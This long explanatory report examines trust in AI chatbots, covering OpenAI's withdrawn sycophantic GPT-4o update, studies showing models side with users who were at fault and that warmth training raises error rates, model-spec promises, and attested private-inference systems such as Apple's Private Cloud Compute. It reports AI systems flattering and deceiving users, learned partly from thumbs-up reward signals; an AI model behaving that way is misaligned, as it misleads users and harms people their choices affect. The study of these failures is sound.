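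Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on prepared questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had reacted positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

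The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A man who asked about his marriage on Wednesday and again on Saturday therefore consulted two different models, with no notice of the change in the chat window.

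Restoring the old version did not end the flattery. Allan Brooks's three weeks of encouragement from ChatGPT came in May, after the rollback.

### Trusting the flatterer more

Experiments published in *Science* in March 2026 suggest that users do not notice flattery and discount it (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). The researchers first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 models from seven developers more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of actions people had taken or were considering. On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the writer did, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

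They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had found the narrator at fault, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that the reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference between the flattering and critical conditions, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

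| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| **How right they felt** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to apologise or make amends** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| **Trust in the adviser's competence** | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in its integrity** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
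| **Willingness to use it again** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect on trust was modest, about half a point, but it went in the wrong direction every time. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

Jacovi and colleagues' difference t(1) − t(0) is a user's trust when the system keeps its contract minus their trust when it breaks it. For a user who relies on a padlock icon, the difference is zero. In these experiments, the contract is that the adviser honestly judges the user's behaviour. If we treat the critical replies as the honest ones, the difference was negative, because participants trusted the adviser more when it broke the contract.

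That reading fits the imagined disputes, where most people agreed that the narrator was at fault, better than it fits the live chats. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both chatbots in the live chats were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to do the opposite. Neither tried to work out who was right. Some participants had presumably behaved well in their conflicts, and they had good reason to distrust a chatbot that kept blaming them.

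A third group with a balanced adviser would have helped show how much people liked flattery and how much they disliked unfair criticism. The researchers say they had no such group because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a company that trains its chatbot to avoid taking sides may still leave users believing it agrees with them.

According to the earlier version, the flattering replies to the imagined disputes came from a GPT-4o model dated November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. On those four disputes, at least, the ordinary model already told people they were right when most readers thought they were wrong.

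### Warmth and wrong answers

People also judge whether a chatbot is on their side by how kind it sounds, which would be a natural cue under goodwill theories of trust. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how training a model to sound kinder affects its accuracy.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

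The warm models were more likely than the originals to answer wrongly, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four subjects, so the lower figures are safer to quote.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the message also said that the user was feeling sad, and such users may particularly want a kind reply. The warm models were also worse at correcting users' mistakes, with an error rate 11 points above that of the originals when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

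The training process itself did not cause this. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong, much as OpenAI did in April 2025.

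The study does not show that a warm chatbot has to be less accurate. The researchers used a simple training method, and a developer could instead reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on replies from therapists who are good at disagreeing kindly. When the researchers only told three of the models to be warm, without training them to be, the models made similar errors, but fewer of them and less consistently. ChatGPT users can now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust its warmth. The study did not test those settings, so it does not show whether they make ChatGPT less accurate.

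### "It will still be here"

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the model came back only for paying subscribers. Some had told the company that they needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

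The model lasted another six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold, but this time OpenAI went ahead. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still reach it through the API.

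The company justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If Rakoff's estimate of more than 800 million weekly users is about right, that could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity, because most users didn't pay and so could not choose it. If one user in 20 had access, for example, then 2% of those with access chose GPT-4o on a given day.

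People who had used GPT-4o kept their old conversations, but newer models now continue them. Someone who adds a message to a chat from 2025 will get an answer from a model that wrote none of the earlier replies. OpenAI had said that feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personality of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after retiring GPT-4o.

None of the four kinds of guarantee protected people who assumed that GPT-4o would stay. OpenAI's January promise to be clear about "what's changing and when" was a promise to give notice. Someone who wants a model that nobody can withdraw has to use one whose weights are public and keep a copy on her own computer. The copy gives her real technical enforcement, but she would need some skill and a powerful computer, and the model would not be GPT-4o.

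The protests do not prove that GPT-4o was good or bad for its users. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise, so users may want to keep a model that is bad for them. But a novelist who had learned to use GPT-4o for plot ideas lost something useful, whether or not it also flattered her.

The two assumptions can also conflict. If a company discovers that a model is bad for people, acting in their interest may mean taking it away, even from those most attached to it. OpenAI cited low usage and better replacements as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o, not harm to users. Given those reasons, 15 days' notice seems short for people who had talked to the model every day for more than a year.

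### What the companies put in writing

A user who wants a firmer basis for trust than a friendly tone can read what the companies say about how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec* (2025), which it has revised several times. The October version opens with "red-line principles" that put human safety and human rights first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, describes how the document works.

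The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI comes first, then the developers who build products on its models, then users. Some of OpenAI's rules are ones that neither developers nor users can override. Most of these forbid the model from contributing to catastrophes or physical harm or breaking the law, and further safeguards apply to users under 18. OpenAI's other rules are defaults. Developers and users can adjust the model's tone freely, but the model should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to.

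OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults, which businesses building on its models can change. Suppose a mattress retailer builds a shopping assistant on one of these models. The retailer can't make the assistant help a customer build a bomb, but it can tell the assistant to flatter customers. A customer may assume that the assistant would tell her if a rival's cheaper mattress suited her back better, but she is relying on a default and can't see whether the retailer has changed it.

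No retailer is involved when people use ChatGPT itself, and OpenAI promises that in its own products it will never use the model's standing instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. This promise is useful, but it would not have protected users from the flattery that weekend in April 2025. The flattery came from training and nobody had intended it, so OpenAI could have kept the promise throughout.

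The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes protections closer to what people expect of a friend. A business may restrict what Claude does, or give it a different name and manner, but may not turn it against the people it is talking to. Whatever the business says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their own interests. The mattress retailer could presumably still have Claude recommend only its own mattresses, but it could not have Claude invent a deadline to frighten someone into buying one.

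### The document and the behaviour

Both documents are published promises about trained dispositions. A company can leave its published text unchanged while the model does something else. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so a careful user who relied on it would have been wrong about GPT-4o for several days. OpenAI now says that the Spec is not a claim that its models already behave as described. The company usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and admits that training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules.

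OpenAI tested how often its models comply with the Spec, using scenarios meant to cover as much of it as possible. It reports that GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models that took over GPT-4o's old conversations, scored 84%. People who lost GPT-4o therefore probably got a model that follows the published rules more often, even if they liked it less.

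The test gives each rule a few scenarios, however often the situation arises in practice, so we can't conclude from these percentages that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks the rules in 13% of ordinary conversations. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. It also judged the older models partly by rules that it wrote after training them, which it says accounts for a small part of the improvement. And an overall score doesn't measure how often the model takes the user's side in a quarrel when it shouldn't, which is what the man with the troubled marriage needs to know.

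*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, divides what outsiders can learn into evidence about a model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's procedures. It finds some of each, with significant gaps in both. Its examples of evidence about behaviour include OpenAI's own account of the April update. That account is unusually frank, and outsiders would know much less about reward signals without it, but OpenAI wrote it only after users had complained.

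### Advertising

In February 2026, days before it withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). This gave users a new reason to ask whose interests the answers serve, because a company that sells advertising usually earns more from a customer who stays for an hour than from one who finishes in five minutes, while a company funded by subscriptions earns the same from both.

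The most relevant promise is in the Model Spec, where OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise is about OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

Answers could favour advertisers directly. Researchers could test for this by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, on the same plan and model, and counting how often it recommends the brand. If ChatGPT normally recommends the brand 30% of the time and advertising raises this to 32%, they would need about 4,300 answers from each period for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. No single customer could notice an increase that small, but it could be worth a great deal to the brand.

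Advertising could also change the answers without favouring anyone's product. If OpenAI gave more weight to signals associated with long conversations, it could produce a more flattering model, as it did in April 2025, even if everyone involved meant to benefit users. Cheng and colleagues have published their questions and scoring method, so outsiders could test whether each new version of ChatGPT sides with users more often. To tell whether advertising caused any increase, they would also need to see the reward signals and their weights, which OpenAI has described only in general terms.

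### "I know it's only software"

Many people who were fond of GPT-4o would consider all this irrelevant. They say it helped them and that they never thought it was a person. This is a good defence against the charge that they were simply deluded. Someone awake with worry at three in the morning may feel better after a kind reply, and the relief is real even if the system that wrote it doesn't care about her. People take comfort from novels and diaries in the same way.

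Knowing that the chatbot is an AI is a weaker defence when the user also acts on what it tells her. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it as less trustworthy than did those who believed a person had written it. But flattery had the same effect on both groups, making them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

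Knowing that the adviser is software may even make matters worse for some people. In the same experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Participants in the live chats used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one. A user can be sure that ChatGPT has no feelings about her and conclude that it has no reason to take her side, even though its training may have given it a strong tendency to do so.

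Users' reports of benefit also leave out other people the advice affects. When a woman asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister, only she can rate the answer. She may press thumbs-up because it made her feel better, even if she owed her sister an apology.

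## Privacy that the machine enforces: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Engineers can try to build a chatbot whose maker cannot read users' questions, even though nobody knows how to build one that gives only good advice. In 2024 Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle itself. A woman who asks her phone to summarise a long exchange with her divorce lawyer may assume that not even Apple can read it. With most AI services, the best support for that assumption is a published promise, but Apple tried to design Private Cloud Compute so that the assumption would be true.

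Ordinary encryption could not stop Apple from reading the requests its servers process. Apple's iMessage uses *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the people in a conversation hold the keys, so Apple can't read their messages. But a server normally has to decrypt a message before a model can summarise it. In theory, a server could compute on the text without decrypting it, but *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that this technique does not yet scale to large language models. Apple's servers therefore have to decrypt each request, and Apple had to find a way to keep itself from accessing the data while they process it.

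### Five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements, each of which rules out something that ordinary cloud services do or could do.

*Stateless computation* means that a server uses a user's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging. This rules out training on the data or retaining it for a set period, such as the 30 days for which OpenAI may keep a deleted or temporary chat.

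*Enforceable guarantees* means that privacy must not depend on any component whose behaviour nobody can constrain. Apple's example is a load balancer, the machine that distributes incoming requests among servers. In an ordinary service it may decrypt the traffic, and an engineer tracing a fault could make it record thousands of requests. Apple's load balancers cannot decrypt requests because they don't have the keys.

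The requirement of *no privileged runtime access* rules out emergency logins. When an ordinary service breaks down, its administrators can usually log in to the servers, where they may copy users' data by accident. Criminals try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers' software.

*Non-targetability* requires that an attacker who takes over a single server be unable to steer a chosen user's requests to it.

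*Verifiable transparency* means that outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it. Without it, nobody outside Apple could check whether the system meets the other four requirements.

### One request

The woman's request for a summary depends on steps that begin before she picks up her phone.

1. When a server starts, its hardware *measures* the software, which means computing a short fingerprint from it. If anyone changes a line of the software, the fingerprint changes too.
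2. The hardware signs this measurement with a key that belongs to that server. The signed statement is an *attestation*. It also vouches for a second key, which the phone can use to encrypt a message that only this server can open.
3. Apple enters the measurement of every release in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple cannot remove an entry without leaving evidence that it did so.
4. The phone asks for a server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without showing whose it is. The load balancer proposes a small group of servers.
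5. The phone checks each server's certificate and looks for its measurement in the log. It encrypts the request only for servers that pass.
6. One server decrypts the messages, the model writes the summary, and the server returns it and deletes the data. Each time the server restarts, it also discards the keys to its storage, so that nobody can read anything left there by mistake.

The fourth step makes it hard to target one person. Apple doesn't give the numbers, but suppose it has 10,000 servers, the phone encrypts each request for 20 of them, and an attacker controls one. The attacker could decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. If someone sends 1,000 requests, the chance that the attacker could read at least one is still up to 86% (1 − 0.998^1000). But the attacker could not choose whose requests to read, and would see them without a name or address attached. This anonymity protects the user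 less if the text itself contains her name, as messages from a lawyer usually do.

### Trust that the phone withdraws

Few iPhone owners have heard of attestation, and most would feel just as safe if Apple dropped it. Jacovi and colleagues test trust by asking whether it would change if the guarantee went away. These owners' trust fails that test if we measure it by how safe they feel, but passes if we measure it by what they expose. If Apple quietly installed software tonight that copied every request, the software's measurement would not be in the log, so the phone would refuse to encrypt anything for those servers. The woman's summary would fail and her messages would stay on her phone, whether or not she knew why.

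Nor would anybody first have to discover the change and tell her, because the phone checks every time, before it sends anything.

The guarantee also protects users from court orders better than a promise to delete does. Under an order like the one that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, Apple would have nothing on its servers to keep. A court could presumably order Apple to write software that does keep requests, but Apple would have to list that software in the public log before any phone would use it.

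However, the phone withdraws its trust only when something goes wrong that it is able to detect.

| What goes wrong | Does the phone stop sending? |
|---|---|
| Apple runs software that is not in the log. | Yes |
| Someone adds a server that has no valid certificate. | Yes |
| The software in the log secretly copies requests. | No, until somebody finds out and Apple withdraws it |
| An attacker physically extracts data from a server's chip. | Not unless someone detects the attack |
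| An update to the phone removes the check. | No |
| The summary is wrong. | No |

### What is left to trust

The phone checks that a release is in the log, but researchers have to judge whether the release is any good. Apple publishes each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so for up to three months phones may use software that outsiders know only by its fingerprint. To encourage inspection, Apple provides a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac and, according to SecurityWeek, pays $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. If nobody inspected the releases, the log would protect users only to the extent that Apple feared being caught later through the permanent record of what it had run.

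An audit of a similar system suggests that inspection can uncover many flaws. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its system before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. In another, attestations were not tied to particular connections, so anyone who broke into one server once could have set up a fake server elsewhere and shown phones the stolen attestation indefinitely.

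Until Meta fixed these faults, WhatsApp's check would have failed the test of warrant in both situations, because the phone would have kept sending. Meta now screens the settings and requires each attestation to include a random number from the phone. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Meta's willingness to be examined is encouraging, but the audit also shows that a hardware check on software is only as strong as the list of things the hardware measures.

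The user also has to trust whoever makes the chips, since a rigged chip could sign a false measurement. In the original system, Apple makes the chips, designs the phone and runs the log. The claim that "not even Apple can read this" therefore still depends on Apple having built the hardware honestly. Apple says it photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and that an observer from outside the company monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accountants Ernst & Young examine Apple's claims about how it prepares this hardware, covering the year to April 2026. These measures reduce what a user has to trust from the daily conduct of every administrator with a password to a manufacturing process that a few outsiders have watched.

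Apple also writes the program on the phone that enforces the check. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the company has published the program's source code, which makes it easier for researchers to notice a weakened check. But most people install updates without thinking about them and have no practical way to examine the copy on their own phone.

### Moving onto Google's servers

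In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA's AI chips and Intel's processors. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

The Intel processors use a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the administrators' tools. Trail of Bits points out that researchers have recently published physical attacks on both Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology, and that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. AMD treats some other kinds of attack as outside the design's scope.

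Apple's design partly accounts for this. The company keeps its own public-style ledger of every Google server in the system, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation backed by at least two independent vendors, so one compromised chip maker should not be enough to defeat the check. In that respect, the Google servers may depend less on any single company than Apple's own do. But Apple doesn't house the Google servers, and more people have physical access to them.

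MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on 8 June that the system was not fully implemented, and Apple said it would build up to the complete set of protections over the summer preview. Someone who tested the new features in June was therefore using a system that carried the Private Cloud Compute name but did not yet have all the protections she associated with that name. Apple also promised researchers access to live servers and an updated security guide later in the year. They need both to check the Google servers as closely as the original ones.

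### Google, WhatsApp and Confer

Other companies now offer AI services that they say they cannot read. They differ mainly in how much an outsider can verify.

| System | Who can check it | What limits the check | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple's Private Cloud Compute** | The phone, on every request, and anyone who inspects the published software | Up to 90 days before publication | On Google's servers as well as Apple's since June 2026 |
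| **Google's Private AI Compute** | NCC Group, a security firm that Google engaged | It reviewed selected components, some of them incompletely | Launched in November 2025 for features on Pixel phones |
| **WhatsApp's Private Processing** | The phone, on every connection, and researchers whom Meta considers eligible | Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private | Technical paper updated in October 2026 |
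| **Confer** | Users, through their own software, and anyone who reads the code | Few people can do this | Still running in November 2026 |

Google uses its system for tasks such as summarising recordings on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. It runs the models on its own AI chips, which it describes as offering protection comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. NCC Group examined the system between April and September 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC found a weakness in the relay that hides users' addresses. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have identified users by comparing the timing of requests. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the relay at once. NCC also found three problems with attestation. Its review is useful evidence about the system as it was that year, but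 it doesn't cover software that Google installed afterwards.

WhatsApp uses Private Processing for features such as summarising unread messages. Meta sends the fingerprint of each release to a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and phones connect only to releases in that log. But Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes it in a footnote as "a simple log maintained by a third party". It lacks a *Merkle tree*, the mathematical structure that would let outsiders prove nobody had altered old entries, so they have to trust Cloudflare more. Meta also logs fingerprints of the models and their standing instructions without releasing the contents. A researcher could tell that the instructions had changed, but not whether they now told the assistant to flatter people.

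Meta built the system so that its messaging service could offer AI without giving up the privacy users expect. It says the system aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption, but acknowledges that it relies on a different technology that requires different guarantees. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are not persuaded that the conflict is over. Their doubt is reasonable, because end-to-end encryption relies on mathematics and on the company never having the key, whereas here the message exists in readable form inside a machine that Meta owns.

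WhatsApp also offers an "Incognito Chat" with its AI. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* links this feature to the same protected hardware. Unlike Chrome's Incognito mode, it is supposed to hide the conversation from Meta. A user who knows the word "incognito" from her browser can't tell from the name which kind of protection she is getting.

Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reports that the whole service, including its language models, is open source, and that users can verify cryptographically that this is the software running. In principle, outsiders can check more of Confer than of any other system in the table. But Apple has far more users, so it presumably attracts more people who look for faults.

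None of the four removes the need to trust hardware. Jones (2025), in *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*, likewise notes that customers of the start-up NEAR AI have to rely on NVIDIA and Intel chips working as advertised. Meta says that defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors, which it does not try to defend against.

OpenAI said in November that it was also testing a private service of this kind, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. Miller also describes how the security researcher HD Moore sent many AI providers prompts containing bogus secrets to see whether anyone would later try to use one. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. This does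 not show that anyone defeated the protected hardware, because a prompt can also leak before it gets there. But users must take a provider's word that it runs models in a trusted execution environment unless their own devices check the attestation.

### A private conversation can still go wrong

Private Cloud Compute guarantees which software handles a request and what happens to the data afterwards. It does not make the model accurate or stop it from telling people what they want to hear. The father who got the wrong dose of fever medicine would have got it just as easily from a server whose data nobody else could read. The attestation might even lead users to trust the answer too much, if they assume that such a carefully built system must also give correct answers.

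The protection also doesn't extend to what is on the phone. The FBI found Heppner's documents in his home, and a summary saved on a seized phone could be just as useful to a prosecutor. The system might have helped him argue that his chats were confidential, since a company can't disclose what it can't read, but the chatbot would still not be a lawyer.

### The price

A system that hides an innocent person's diary also hides threats. Anthropic could report the Florida woman who wrote about shooting up a sheriff's office only because its monitoring flagged the conversation and its staff read it. No team could have flagged or read that conversation on servers that keep no data and don't identify the user.

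Marlinspike sees that as a reason to build such systems. He says AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). The phrase is strong, but the monitoring that caught one threat also has to scan the conversations of millions of people who made no threats.

Private systems can still refuse harmful requests. Meta allows for models that classify what users send, and has designed the traffic between its servers so that the amount of data doesn't reveal the result to the company. The assistant could therefore decline to help someone make a poison. But nobody would learn that the same person had asked 40 times in different words, and with anonymous credentials the company could not close that person's account over it. This hardly matters for summaries of unread messages, but it matters more for a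 general assistant like Confer. Having no human review at all will become harder to defend as such assistants become more capable.

The companies also lose a way to discover their own mistakes. OpenAI could have searched its stored conversations for people in Allan Brooks's condition, though it didn't. A company that stores nothing has to rely on users to share their own copies. WhatsApp makes this easier by letting people export a report of what they sent, what came back and which attested servers handled it, but the reports are off by default.

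Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a private chat system on an NVIDIA chip and found that the privacy protections added negligible delay once the model was large enough. Memory is a bigger problem than speed. WhatsApp's servers don't retain each exchange, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every new message, and the servers have to process it from the beginning. A memory like ChatGPT's would need to be on the user's device or in storage that only her device can unlock, and she would be responsible for keeping it safe.

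Some features send data outside the private system. When WhatsApp's assistant needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user each query, and limits queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt. But even a short query, such as "can I stop lithium while pregnant" (33 characters), can reveal private details, and the search engine has to be able to read it. Users can turn web search off, but the assistant then has to rely on its training, which may be out of date.

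## How to check whether a trust frame is warranted

An iPhone checks Apple's servers before every request. Most assumptions in a trust frame have no such automatic check, so a person has to check them, and can do so in seven steps.

1. Write each assumption as a sentence that could be false.
2. Name who would have to keep it.
3. Find the guarantee behind it, and its kind.
4. Ask what would look different if the guarantee were absent.
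5. Find who receives a complaint and can fix the fault.
6. Weigh the stakes.
7. Decide whether to rely, verify or abstain.

Suppose a tenant in England gets a letter on 3 June 2026 telling her that her landlord has begun eviction proceedings. A housing charity has a chatbot on its website, and she asks it for the last day on which she can contest the eviction. It replies that she has until 24 June. (The tenant, the charity and the date are all invented.)

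"The real deadline is 24 June or later" is a better start to the list than "The chatbot is trustworthy", because it would be false if the court's deadline were 17 June. Nothing she could find out would clearly refute the second claim. Writing out the deadline claim also shows which errors matter. If the deadline is 30 June, the chatbot is wrong, but she will respond six days early and lose nothing.

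| What she assumes | Who would have to keep it | The guarantee, if any | What would look different without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real deadline is 24 June or later. | The charity, which maintains the guidance, and the company that supplies the model | A trained disposition to repeat the guidance correctly | Nothing in the chat |
| A housing adviser has checked this answer. | The charity | None, unless the charity promises it | Nothing in the chat |
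| The charity will have to compensate her if the date is wrong. | The charity, and a court if it refuses | Possibly a legal duty | Nothing until she makes a claim |
| Her landlord will not see her question. | The charity and its supplier | A published promise in the privacy notice, and data protection law | The wording of the notice, perhaps |

The last column puts into practice Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether trust would change if the guarantee went away. Almost everything the tenant can see in the chat window would be the same without a guarantee, so she has to look elsewhere, for example by opening the page that the answer came from. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count, for the reasons Allan Brooks discovered.

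The date could be wrong even if nothing has malfunctioned. New rules abolished "no fault" evictions in England on 1 May 2026, according to the housing officer Ernie Capener in *AI-generated complaints are arriving, and we are not prepared*. A chatbot that draws on guidance last edited in April could repeat it accurately and still mislead her. The chatbot could also give her the law of another place. In The Conversation's *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Open University researchers put six typical legal questions to chatbots, and the first answers often relied on American law without making this obvious. Those chatbots are long obsolete, but Wales has its own housing law, and a tenant in Cardiff may not think to mention where she lives.

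It is uncertain whether the charity would have to compensate her. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects English courts to handle such claims much as the Canadian tribunal handled Jake Moffatt's, but says it is unsettled how often an organisation must test its chatbot and which warnings would protect it. Even if the tenant's claim succeeded, she would get money, perhaps a year later, rather than her flat.

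### Who hears about a mistake

If the charity's guidance is out of date, an adviser with access to the page can correct it. If the guidance is right but the model's answer misstates it, the charity may need its supplier to fix the problem. Feedback from a thumbs-down button that feeds a monthly satisfaction score doesn't reach the adviser or the supplier. The tenant can ask the charity in advance who corrects the chatbot's answers. A reply that names a team is more useful than "we value your feedback", which doesn't answer the question.

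Consentful Cybernetics requires every trust claim about AI to have a "breach recipient", someone who learns of the failure and has the authority to change whatever caused it, and treats a claim without one as only theatre. The rule is too strict for some technical guarantees. A model running on a laptop with the network off keeps a chat on that laptop even if its developer has gone bankrupt and nobody answers complaints. The rule seems right for anything that goes out of date, such as a legal deadline, because an answer that nobody can correct will eventually be wrong and stay wrong.

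Although a complaint comes too late to help the person who makes it, a tenant still has a selfish reason to ask about the complaint procedure. Earlier tenants' complaints may have led to the correction of an error that would have affected her.

### What a wrong date would cost

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981/82, compared trusting someone to placing a bet. The model is better known from his 1990 book, *Foundations of social theory*. Let p be the chance that an assumption holds, G what the person gains if it does, and L what she loses if it doesn't. On average, trusting brings her pG and costs her (1 − p)L, so it pays if

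p/(1 − p) > L/G, or equivalently p > L/(G + L).

Suppose the tenant could get the right date from an adviser by waiting an afternoon. Relying on the chatbot saves her that afternoon, which is worth £20 to her. If she misses the deadline, she loses £5,000 in moving costs, a new deposit and higher rent. She should then rely on the chatbot only if p is above 5,000/5,020, or 99.6%, which means that at most about one answer in 250 can give a date that is too late.

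Her third option is to phone the court to confirm the date. This takes time worth £5 to her, and we assume it removes the risk. The table shows the average result of each choice compared with waiting for the adviser.

| Chance that the date is too late | Rely on the chatbot | Use the chatbot, then phone the court | Wait for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −£482 | £15 | £0 |
| 1 in 100 | −£30 | £15 | £0 |
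| 1 in 500 | £10 | £15 | £0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | £17 | £15 | £0 |

If 1 in 500 answers contains a harmful error, relying on the chatbot passes Coleman's rule, but phoning the court is still better. The rule compares trusting with not trusting and leaves out checking. She should make the £5 call unless harmful errors are rarer than about 1 in 1,000 (£5 divided by £5,000). If she can't reach the court or any other source, and the error rate is above 1 in 250, she should wait for the adviser instead of relying on the chatbot.

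Coleman assumes someone with no aversion to risk. Few tenants would consider losing a home exactly 250 times as bad as losing an afternoon. If this tenant would find losing the home as bad as losing £20,000, the threshold for trust rises to 99.9%.

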